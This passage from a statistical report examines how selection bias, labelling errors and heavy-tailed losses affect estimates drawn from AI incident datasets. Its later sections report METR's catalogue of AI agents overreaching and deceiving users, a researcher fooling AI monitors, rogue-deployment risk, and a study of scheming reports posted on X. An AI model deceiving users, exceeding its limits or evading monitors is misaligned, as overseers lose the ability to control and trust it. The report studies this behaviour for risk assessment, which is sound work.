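To derive the formula, let G be 1 for AI failures that involved fraud and 0 for the rest, and let R be 1 for failures in the dataset and 0 for the rest. The average of R over all failures is f, so the fraud share in the dataset is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true share leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square-root term, √((1 − f)/f).

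The identity is exact whether the data came from software, editors or a lottery, provided the recorded values are right. Random sampling keeps ρ tiny, typically around 0.0003 in a population of 10 million, but ρ can be far larger for any other kind of dataset.

A dataset's *effective sample size* is the number of randomly drawn cases that would give an equally accurate estimate on average. Setting the square of Meng's expression equal to σ²/n gives

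effective size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

Suppose 10 million AI failures have happened and a scraper has recorded 100,000 of them, or 1%. If ρ is 0.05, the effective size is

0.01 / (0.99 × 0.0025) ≈ 4.

So 100,000 records are as informative about the fraud share as four failures drawn at random. If fraud makes up 20% of all failures, the identity gives an error of 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.4, or 20 points, and fraud's share of the dataset will be about 40%. A standard 95% interval around that figure would extend only 0.3 points on each side. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this problem, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

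A correlation of 0.05 reflects a strong bias in this example, though it sounds negligible. It means that the scraper records 2% of frauds but only 0.75% of other failures, so a fraud is 2.7 times as likely to be recorded. When a dataset covers a small part of the population, even extreme selection produces a small correlation. Meng shows that with 1% coverage and an outcome that splits the population in half, ρ can't exceed about 0.10.

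For incident data it is easier to think about the ratio of the two chances. If cases in a category are k times as likely to be recorded as other cases, the bias in the category's share is

b = p(1 − p)(k − 1) / (1 + p(k − 1)).

The table applies this to a true fraud share of 20% and a dataset that covers 1% of failures.

| Chance of recording a fraud, relative to other failures | Fraud share in the dataset | Correlation ρ | Effective sample size |
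|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 21.6% | 0.004 | 650 |
| 1.5 times | 27.3% | 0.018 | 30 |
| 2 times | 33.3% | 0.034 | 9 |
| 2.7 times | 40.3% | 0.051 | 4 |
| 5 times | 55.6% | 0.089 | 1.3 |

The effective size for a ratio of 2 is nine, the same number the break-even formula gave for the fraud example. The two formulas are the same calculation with the bias written differently.

The ratio formula doesn't include the number of records. If the scraped dataset grew from 100,000 failures to a million and frauds remained twice as likely to be included, the fraud share in the dataset would still be 33% and the effective size would still be nine. In Meng's terms, coverage would rise from 1% to 10%, but the correlation would rise from 0.034 to 0.11 and cancel the gain.

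A large biased dataset needs very high coverage to outweigh a small survey. In Meng's example, the administrative dataset with 80% coverage beats the survey unless its correlation is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. At 50% coverage, the factor falls to 13. A register that companies had to fill in by law might reach such coverage for some kinds of AI failure. For the kinds that end up in news archives, nobody knows how many occurred, so the coverage can't be calculated.

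A published "effective sample size" can hide the problem, because survey researchers also use the term for an older measure that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's measure accounts for the extra variance from weighting some people more heavily than others, but not for selection bias. The same dataset can therefore have a very large effective sample size by Kish's definition and a single-digit one by Meng's.

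One can't estimate ρ from the dataset itself, since every case in it has R = 1. Elections allow a check because the votes are eventually counted. Meng used a large online survey from 2016 and the official results to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters, who were slightly less likely to respond than others. If the polls of that autumn had together reached 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size would have made them about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same pattern in 2024, when the errors in estimating Trump's support stayed within the usual margins in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

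### Vaccination surveys

COVID-19 vaccination provided an unusually good test of survey accuracy, because health authorities counted the doses while survey companies asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The surveys ran from January to May 2021 and asked about first doses.

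| Survey | Average responses | Recruitment | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users in their news feed | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Emails and texts to a random selection of households with known contact details | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel, recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 points too high |

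In April, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10, although its effective size by Kish's definition was about 170,000. The break-even formula gives a similar answer for May. With true uptake at around 60%, a survey with a 17-point bias is about as accurate as a random sample of eight people. The Axios–Ipsos survey had the fewest responses, but its intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

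The benchmark was imperfect because states sent in some records late, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the comparison assuming the CDC's count was off by 5% in either direction. The Facebook survey's error was then between 14 and 20 points and the Axios–Ipsos survey's between 1 and 7, so the ranking of the two didn't depend on the exact benchmark.

Much of the difference came from who took part. The Facebook survey underrepresented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 points and didn't weight its responses by education. People with degrees were more likely to be vaccinated. Ipsos, by contrast, provided tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home.

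Weighting afterwards was a poor substitute for careful recruitment. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but the result was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues weighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March only by age and gender, as Facebook had done, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. The same problem may affect incident data, since people sometimes hope to repair a skewed collection by reweighting it on the few characteristics it records, such as country or sector.

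Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, disputed some of these conclusions in *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the paper. They agreed that the survey overestimated uptake, but objected that Meng's identity doesn't allow for wrong answers. Suppose an interviewer visits a perfectly random sample and is so intimidating that everyone claims to have had the vaccine. Anyone who puts the resulting error into the formula will get a large ρ and wrongly attribute it to selection bias. They also noted that Axios–Ipsos had worded its question differently. It asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, which may have made it easier for them to admit that they hadn't had it themselves.

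Bradley and colleagues accept in the published version that ρ is no longer strictly a correlation when answers are wrong, but maintain that the effective sample size still measures the total error. That is enough for someone who only needs to know how far to trust a figure. The objection is still important for improving an AI incident dataset, because a skewed fraud share could come from a bad classifier or from bad selection, and expert labels would correct only the classifier's errors.

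Reinhart and Tibshirani's other main objection was that they had designed the survey to detect changes. The premise about levels does matter here. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that the same Facebook survey had a median effective sample size of 10,113 for week-to-week changes in vaccine uptake, compared with 15 for the level of uptake.

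Not all small surveys are as accurate as the carefully designed one in the American results. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 survey estimates of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 with an official benchmark. Of these, 29 were significantly wrong, and the median error was 9.8 points.

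The closest parallel to a curated dataset is a telephone survey in India of about 2,700 people a week by the polling organisation CVoter. It used probability sampling, and after weighting, its respondents closely matched the census on age, gender, education and whether they lived in the countryside. Yang and colleagues compared it with the Indian edition of the Facebook survey, which had about 25,000 responses a week. The Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, and CVoter's by 14. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for CVoter's.

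The smaller survey did better than the larger one, as the argument predicts, but it had still lost almost all of its value. About 55% of the people CVoter approached responded, slightly more than the 50% for Axios–Ipsos, so a low response rate can't explain why CVoter did so much worse. Presumably the Indians who answered differed from those who didn't in ways that age, gender and education don't capture. A sample can match the population on every characteristic researchers check and still give a badly wrong estimate of the one they are studying.

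### Protest records coded by machine and by hand

Political scientists have argued about curated and scraped data for longer than AI researchers have. They use news reports to build databases of protests, conflicts and diplomatic exchanges, some coded by people and some by software. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, compared four of them on protests:

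- **GDELT**, a fully automated global database, which relied on dictionaries of phrases to classify single sentences.
- **ICEWS**, an automated database that the defence company Lockheed Martin maintained.
- **The Gold Standard Report**, which the non-profit MITRE coded by hand from local and international newswires in Latin America.
- **SPEED**, a University of Illinois database in which people and software shared the work.

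They first checked whether the databases showed protests rising and falling at the same times. Across Latin America, the average correlation with the hand-coded data was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two automated databases agreed only slightly better with each other, at 0.317. GDELT recorded a protest on the same day as SPEED 17.2% of the time, and ICEWS 10.3%.

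Agreement improved when the researchers counted by week or month instead of by day. It was also better for countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil, and during major events. For example, both automated databases captured the surge of protests in Venezuela in early 2014.

Low agreement doesn't show which database is wrong, so Wang and colleagues also followed GDELT's links to the original articles. They removed articles that lacked protest vocabulary or concerned another date, merged duplicates, and used a classifier to separate actual protests from planned ones and other subjects. Only 21% of the working links led to an actual protest. The classifier accepted 49.5% of the 113,932 records that remained after the earlier steps, and the researchers found a similar figure when people coded 1,000 records. ICEWS did much better, with about 80% of its keyword-filtered events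 classified as protests.

These results support the premise that expert labels are less biased, at least for the software of the time, but they are weaker evidence about today's programs. GDELT matched phrases within one sentence and often counted an article about a past protest as a new protest. The language model behind RiskNet processes the whole article, and 90% of the articles it flagged were flagged correctly. As automatic labels improve, b gets smaller and it takes more expert labels to beat them.

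The comparison also can't show whether the hand-coded database captured the protests that actually took place. MITRE's coders worked from newswires, so the dataset that Wang and colleagues describe as an attempt at "ground truth" omits any march that no agency reported, as does GDELT. The vaccination studies could check survey results against health authorities' counts, which didn't depend on who answered a survey. No comparable count exists for protests or for AI failures.

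### Why the argument does not favour existing curated datasets

The Axios–Ipsos survey worked because Ipsos could start from a list of nearly every postal address in the United States. Nobody has a comparably complete list of AI failures. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC contain only failures that people noticed, reported and chose to add, so neither is a random sample, and Meng's identity applies to them just as it does to scraped data.

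Li and colleagues classified 499 generative AI incidents by hand. If malicious use was twice as likely as other failures to reach the databases, the 499 cases give about as accurate an estimate of its share of all failures as eight randomly sampled cases would. If it was five times as likely, they are about as useful as one random case. These figures assume that every label is correct.

A curated and a scraped dataset can also have the same selection bias. If frauds are again 20% of failures, but are twice as likely as other failures to enter either dataset, a collection the size of CSET's, with 214 perfectly labelled incidents, has a typical error of 13.7 points. A scraped dataset of 100,000 equally well-labelled incidents has a typical error of 13.3 points. The curated dataset is slightly worse because it has the same bias and more random error.

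The curated collection is more accurate if its editors select cases more evenly than the scraper does. If they reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.5 by searching for failures that newspapers neglect, the typical error of their 214 cases falls to 7.9 points, far below the scraper's. But if the editors' ratio is 2 and the scraper's is 1.5, the scraper is more accurate by a similar margin.

Someone defending curated data could reply that real surveys aren't perfectly random either. Half the people Axios–Ipsos approached didn't respond, yet Yang and colleagues calculate that its median effective sample size was 859 out of about 1,000. Perhaps an imperfect collection of incidents can be that good too.

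The two cases differ in where self-selection begins. Meng shows that a dataset's error, divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size, equals ρ times roughly the square root of the population size. Bradley and colleagues point out that the relevant population is the group in which self-selection starts. For Axios–Ipsos, that may be only the 2,000 or so people invited to a wave, which makes the multiplier about 45. For a survey that stops being representative at the start, it is all 255 million American adults, and the multiplier is about 16,000. Incident databases resemble the second kind of survey because selection begins with all AI failures, when someone either notices the failure or doesn't.

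We also can't say how biased the curated collections are. Calculating ρ requires the true answer. Meng suggests borrowing a value from a similar dataset whose error is known, but no such dataset exists for AI incidents. A researcher can still try several plausible ratios, as in the example of malicious use, and report how much the answer changes. If a conclusion holds for ratios from one half to five, selection is unlikely to have produced it.

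The four-premise argument does work where someone can list the whole population and sample from it. RiskNet's test articles were drawn at random from AI news, so a few hundred expert labels can give a better estimate than the model of how many such articles describe an incident. Pinterest can do the same with its own posts. An AI company could draw 1,500 conversations at random from its logs and have experts label them. If 2% contained a failure, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, and it would be a rate per conversation, which no public incident dataset provides. It would cover only failures that a reader can recognise from the conversation, so it could miss advice that turned out to be harmful a month later.

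## Estimating severity and rare disasters

The rate of failures per conversation doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. If 1,000 users each lose $50 to bad advice and one company loses $50 million, the users account for nearly all of the failures, but the company suffers 99.9% of the damage. A random sample of a few hundred failures will usually give a fair idea of how common a problem such as fraud is, but it may contain none of the events that caused most of the harm.

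### The severity scale

The MIT tracker uses a scale that Mylius built on CSET's taxonomy. It originally covered ten kinds of harm: injury or death, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, offensive or malicious content, discrimination, breaches of privacy, violations of human or civil rights, and harm to democratic norms. Each kind gets a score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The research group MIT FutureTech used the ten-part scale in a survey of experts and published the scale's thresholds. The table gives the thresholds for three of the ten kinds of harm.

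| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
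| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

These scores rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The man in Indore who lost $2,000 to a cloned voice would score 1 for financial loss, and the scam platform linked to $75 million would score 3. The second loss is 37,500 times the first, but its score is only three times as high. Averaging the scores is just as misleading. Two incidents that each kill ten people have an average physical score of 3, and so do a harmless incident and one that kills two million people.

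Scores for different kinds of harm are even harder to combine. A single death, a loss of $1 million and a leak of half a million people's data are all level 3 on the scale. Adding the scores treats these as equally bad, but Mylius says the levels are not equivalent across categories.

A common way to avoid adding up scores for different kinds of harm is to use an incident's highest score in any category, which is one of the filters on the MIT AI Risk Repository's timeline of incidents. But the result depends on the number of categories. The tracker now has 13, after the MIT AI Risk Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. These additions can raise an incident's highest score but never lower it, so incidents could appear more severe in the new version when only the categories had changed.

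Low scores also need careful interpretation, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, and the scale doesn't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. That figure, like Li and colleagues' count of three resource-related cases, is a poor guide to AI's total environmental harm.

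CSET's earlier severity labels count harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database defines "moderate" harm to include cases where people were nearly injured, so a car that hits a pedestrian and a car that just misses one can get the same label. The 12 incidents that CSET rated as moderate may therefore include some in which no one was harmed.

Labelling errors matter more when estimating severity than when counting failures. Each step on the financial scale is roughly a hundredfold increase, so a rating that is off by two points, as some of the tracker's are, can misstate a loss by a factor of about 10,000.

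### The Pareto distribution

Researchers often describe losses with a few enormous values using the *Pareto distribution*. If the smallest loss worth recording is m, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α.

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is about 16 times as rare when α = 1.2, and 100 times as rare when α = 2. A smaller exponent therefore gives the distribution a "heavier tail", meaning more disasters.

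When α is greater than 1, a short calculation gives the share of all harm that comes from the worst events. The harm from events above a threshold t, as a fraction of the total, is (t / m)^(1 − α). If the events above t are the worst fraction q, then q = (m / t)^α, and substituting this gives

share of total harm = q^(1 − 1/α).

With α = 1.2, the worst 1% of events account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of the total harm, and the worst one event in a million accounts for 10% on average. With α = 1.5, the worst 1% account for about 22%.

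When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. As an analyst collects more events, the sample average will climb, because eventually one event will be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

### When a search for the worst cases helps

Suppose one million AI failures have each cost at least $1,000, and α is 1.2. The average loss is then $6,000 and the expected total is $6 billion. The worst 1,000 failures account for about $1.9 billion of that, roughly the same as the mildest 900,000 combined. Experts who found and checked those 1,000 cases would therefore capture about as much of the harm as a scraper that recorded all 900,000 of the mildest.

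Experts' time is also best spent checking the largest cases. If a program records a $2,000 fraud that never happened, the total hardly changes, but if it records a forecast loss of $100 million as a real one, it adds as much to the total as 16,700 average failures.

If the loss figures are accurate, the sum of the experts' cases is a sound lower bound on total harm, but their average greatly overstates the typical loss. The worst 1,000 failures cost about $1.9 million each, more than 300 times the true average. Multiplying that figure by a million failures would give a total of $1.9 trillion instead of $6 billion.

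Much weaker selection can also noticeably raise the average recorded loss. If a failure's chance of being recorded rises by only 26% for each tenfold increase in the loss, the recorded losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.1 instead of 1.2, and their average is about $11,000 instead of $6,000. News coverage probably favours large losses more strongly than that, which affects both curated and scraped datasets.

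A small random sample can easily lead to the opposite error. A sample of 100 failures would include none of the worst 1% more than a third of the time, and the estimated average loss would then be about $3,250.

### How unstable tail estimates are

All of these calculations assume that we know α, and estimating it takes a lot of data. The standard error of the usual estimate is about α / √n, where n counts only events in the tail. With 100 events and a true exponent of 1.2, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.96 to 1.44. If the exponent is 1.44, the worst 1% of events account for about a quarter of the harm, while at 0.96 the average harm per event is infinite. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 2,200 events, all with accurately measured losses and no selection bias.

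In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) analysed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, which each killed between 1,000 and 16.6 million people in battle. A power law, the general form of the Pareto distribution, fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths. Clauset's exponent of 1.53 describes the density of the distribution and is 1 higher than the α used here. The equivalent α is therefore 0.53, which implies an infinite average.

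The average death toll of a war can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) accounted for this limit in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected data on 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and transformed the death tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity. They then fitted the tail on the transformed scale and converted it back, which gave a finite average that allows for wars larger than any yet seen. Their tail exponent was about 0.67.

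Cirillo and Taleb found that the plain average death toll of recorded wars was too low, because the record is too short to contain a representative number of the largest wars. After they scaled past deaths to today's population, the average was too low by a factor of between 1.9 and 2.9, depending on the minimum size of war they considered. Without the scaling, the factor was between 1.6 and 7.5.

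When they removed up to 10% of the wars at random, their exponent still implied an infinite average (before allowing for the population limit) in more than 99% of the trials. It implied a finite average only when most of the removed wars were among the largest, such as the two world wars. Missing minor wars therefore hardly affects this result, but missing one of the largest can affect it greatly.

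Terrorism has many more recorded events, but a large dataset didn't settle the shape of the tail there either. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used records of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their data (the next largest attack killed about 500), and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of at least one attack as large as September 11.

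| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The data couldn't show which model was right, because all of them fit the observed attacks about equally well and differ mainly beyond the observed range. Most of the 13,274 records also contributed little to the estimates, because the models in the table mainly describe attacks that killed ten or more people, and only about 8% of attacks in the decade to 2007 did. Another 10,000 records of attacks with one or two deaths would barely have changed the estimates.

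Cyber losses are probably a closer parallel to AI failures, and whether their average appears finite depends on the dataset. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies that put the tail exponent at 0.6 to 0.7, which implies an infinite average. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a finite average in a French police database of more than 200,000 records.

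The source of the cases may explain some of this disagreement. The French database holds complaints from individuals and companies in rural areas and the outskirts of towns, where there are probably few very large companies. Its largest losses are therefore probably smaller than those in a database of corporate losses. The way cases enter a dataset can change the apparent risk of disaster as well as the shares of different categories.

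Large cyber datasets also shrink when an analysis needs the size of each loss. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 events that the company Advisen had gathered from news media, regulators and other public sources. Only 3,792, under 3%, had both a monetary loss and the company details that the analysis required. Average losses in those events rose over time, whereas two earlier studies of other data found that they fell.

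An AI dataset would probably shrink in a similar way. If the tail exponent were 1.2, only about one in 250 failures that cost more than $1 million would cost more than $100 million. The AI Incident Database has about 1,600 incidents of every kind, so it probably contains too few large, well-documented losses to estimate the tail.

### RiskNet's exponent measures news coverage

Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of news reports in each RiskNet cluster and obtained an exponent of 2.53. This exponent does not directly measure harm. About 30% of the clusters have a single report, another 67% have between 2 and 20, and a few have more than 100. They interpret this pattern as differences in media attention.

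The 2.53 figure describes news coverage, not harm, so putting it into the formula above would wrongly imply that the worst 1% of AI incidents cause only 6% of the harm. Even for news coverage, 6% is too low if 2.53 is a density exponent, as is usual for such fits. In that case α would be 1.53, and the most-reported 1% of incidents would get about 20% of the reports.

An incident's news coverage can also be far out of proportion to its harm. A chatbot's embarrassing answer may appear in 100 newspapers, while a faulty benefits system that impoverishes thousands of families may appear in one. The software's limit of 150 similar reports per search probably also cut the largest clusters short, which matter most for estimating a tail.

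### Events that have never happened

No dataset of past incidents contains an AI catastrophe that killed a million people. That absence is evidence that such events are uncommon, and the *rule of three* quantifies the strength of that evidence.

Suppose an AI system performs n independent tasks, each with the same probability p of causing a disaster. The chance of seeing no disasters is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

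(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 / n. If no failures occur in 1,000 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3% per task, and if none occur in 3 million, it is about one in a million.

This is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, and even a low limit can allow many disasters. If people run 100 million tasks a day, a risk of one in a million per task would mean 100 disasters a day. Counting years instead of tasks gives an even weaker limit because there are so few years. Ten years without a disaster are compatible with an annual risk of up to 26%.

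The rule also depends on assumptions that AI systems often violate:

- **The risk stays the same.** If a developer replaces a model that has completed 3 million clean tasks with a new one that has completed 3,000, the bound for the new model on its own record is one in 1,000. The old record helps only to the extent that the new model would fail in the same ways.
- **The tasks are independent.** A software fault that appears only on 29 February will not show up in a million tasks on 28 February. Copies of one model share their faults, so a million tasks under similar conditions can amount to very few real trials.
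- **Someone would notice a disaster.** If people would recognise only one in ten, the bound is 30 / n. This matters less for mass deaths than for, say, a model that quietly leaks secrets.

The long period without a world war shows how easily people can read too much into a record without disasters. Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with more than 5 million deaths had occurred about 93 years apart on average. If such wars happen at random at that constant rate, about half the gaps between them should last 60 years or more. Clauset calculates that the relative scarcity of large wars since 1940 would have to last another 100 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

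When records are too sparse, analysts can ask experts. MIT FutureTech asked its experts to divide 100 points among the five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks, according to how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. Banking regulators took a similar approach to rare losses. The Basel II rules required banks' internal models to include scenario analysis as well as loss data, as Malavasi and colleagues explain. Expert forecasts can take account of changes in technology that past data can't reflect. But nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe against a record of similar ones, so an expert's probability is a different kind of evidence from an expert's label on an event that happened.

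### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

Researchers can learn about disasters before they happen by studying near misses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Its purpose is to help judge the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

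METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests of models' capabilities. A language model agent searched public documents and found 24 more, 21 in Anthropic's published safety assessments of its models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and believes that most of the public cases happened during real use.

METR rates each case for *overreach*, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for *deception*, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier concerns the limits of the task itself, and the highest concerns resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier, which is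 awkward because seven of them involve Opus 4.7 itself.

METR's tiers suit near misses better than a scale of actual harm does. Most near misses would score "negligible" on the MIT scale because they caused little damage. METR's tiers record how many safeguards still stood between the agent and serious damage, which is more relevant to future disasters.

The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that involved cheating, and picked the 18 it considered most interesting after a quick review. The 25 cases that combined overreach with deception make up 57% of the catalogue, but that figure depends on what METR found interesting and what companies chose to publish.

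The most reassuring finding is that no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. The rule of three can't validly turn this into an upper bound of about 7%, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. For the same reason, the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they never happen. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or didn't report.

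Companies also had considerable control over what became public. METR first collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which discloses that the four participating companies could redact non-public information and withdraw without anyone being told. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

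METR combined the incidents with other evidence to judge whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The incidents bear mostly on motive, and tests of the models' abilities and of companies' monitoring supplied much of the other evidence. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

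### From minor incidents to catastrophe

The terrorism study provides some of the best evidence for extrapolating from small events. Under every model, an attack the size of September 11 had at least an 11% chance of occurring, even when September 11 was left out of the data. Clauset and Woodard obtained a similar result using only attacks from before September 2001. The smaller attacks contained enough information to show that a government would have been badly wrong to treat the largest attack on record as the worst possible one.

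Their forecasts also suggest that a major attack is more likely when smaller attacks are more frequent. Over ten years, they put the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 at 19% to 46% with about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and at 4% to 12% with 400 a year. If AI disasters arise in the same way, reducing the number of minor failures would reduce the risk of a major one.

The main objection is that small and large events may have different causes. Clauset and Woodard assumed that a single global process produces attacks of all sizes, and that each attack is independent of the others. Paddock notes in *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the published discussion of their paper, that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard also warn that large attacks might become rarer faster than small ones, in which case their method would overestimate the risk.

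For AI, some direct evidence suggests that the causes differ. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Counting the first kind of behaviour more accurately wouldn't reveal how likely the second is. The same doubt applies to the hundreds of scheming incidents that users posted on X.

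Someone could reply that a catastrophe could arise from the same motive as the minor incidents. An agent that ignores restrictions to finish a task could do great damage if the task were big enough and the agent had enough ability and access. On this view, the minor incidents show that the first step towards a disaster already happens regularly, and the remaining question is how well the safeguards work.

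That suggests estimating the number of disasters by multiplying the number of minor incidents by the chance that every safeguard fails. With 1,000 incidents a year and three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of what reaches them, one incident a year gets through. If each stops 95%, one gets through every eight years. But if each stops 90% and the last two share a weakness, so that anything that passes the second also passes the third, ten a year get through. The estimate depends much more on the safeguards than on whether the dataset contains 900 incidents or 1,100.

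Incident reports seldom show how well safeguards would work, but a deliberate test can. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of an AI agent and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. One such test gives better evidence about the chance of a major failure than thousands more reports of minor ones, although it applies only to the monitors and models of that time.

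## When the large automatic dataset is the better choice

For everyday failures, a large, imperfect dataset can be more useful than a small, careful one. The argument for a few hundred expert labels assumed that they came from a random sample of the right cases and that the question was about a level, such as the share of incidents that involve fraud. An automatic dataset can do better if curated collections leave out the failure, if someone needs the answer quickly, if the question is about change and the dataset's errors stay the same, or if the data cover a population of known size.

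A scraped dataset can include cases that no editor has seen and that expert labels therefore can't describe. One such case, if well documented, at least proves that the behaviour occurs.

Delay can make a count as inaccurate as bias does. If a type of failure grows by 47% a month, a perfect count that arrives two months late is 54% below the current level. A scraped count that misses half of all failures but arrives immediately is 50% below, so it is slightly more accurate.

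For questions about change, let N₁ and N₂ be the true number of failures in two periods, and r₁ and r₂ the chance that a failure gets into the dataset. Leaving false alarms aside,

recorded growth = (N₂ / N₁) × (r₂ / r₁).

If the chance of a failure being recorded stays the same, it cancels out when two periods are compared, even if the dataset misses 99% of failures. A larger dataset then gives a more precise estimate of the change. When a curated collection goes from 20 cases in one period to 30 in the next, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 15% fall to a 164% rise. When a scraped dataset goes from 2,000 to 3,000, the interval runs from a 42% rise to a 59% rise. The Facebook vaccination survey similarly tracked weekly changes in vaccination far better than it measured the overall level.

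The scheming study by the Loss of Control Observatory depends on covering many cases, collecting them quickly and tracking change over time. Its cases don't come from a population of known size, which only the AI companies' own usage logs can provide.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X with more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 terms for misbehaviour. Some of these terms, such as "plan", "problem" and "hallucinate", match many irrelevant posts, so a cheap model screened all 3,391,950 posts and was instructed to keep doubtful ones. It removed 94.6%, leaving 183,420.

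Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored it from 0 to 9. Posts that scored 5 or more counted as credible reports.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or an obvious error, joke or advertisement | Excluded |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Excluded |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an ordinary error is still a plausible explanation | Excluded |
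| 5 | Clear evidence that scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong evidence of behaviour that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

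The scoring instructions were cautious. The model had to choose the lower score when in doubt, assume an ordinary error if scheming was uncertain, and give 0 to any post without a transcript. Even so, 74% of the incidents received the lowest score that counted, so a cut-off of 6 would have reduced the reported total from 698 to 182.

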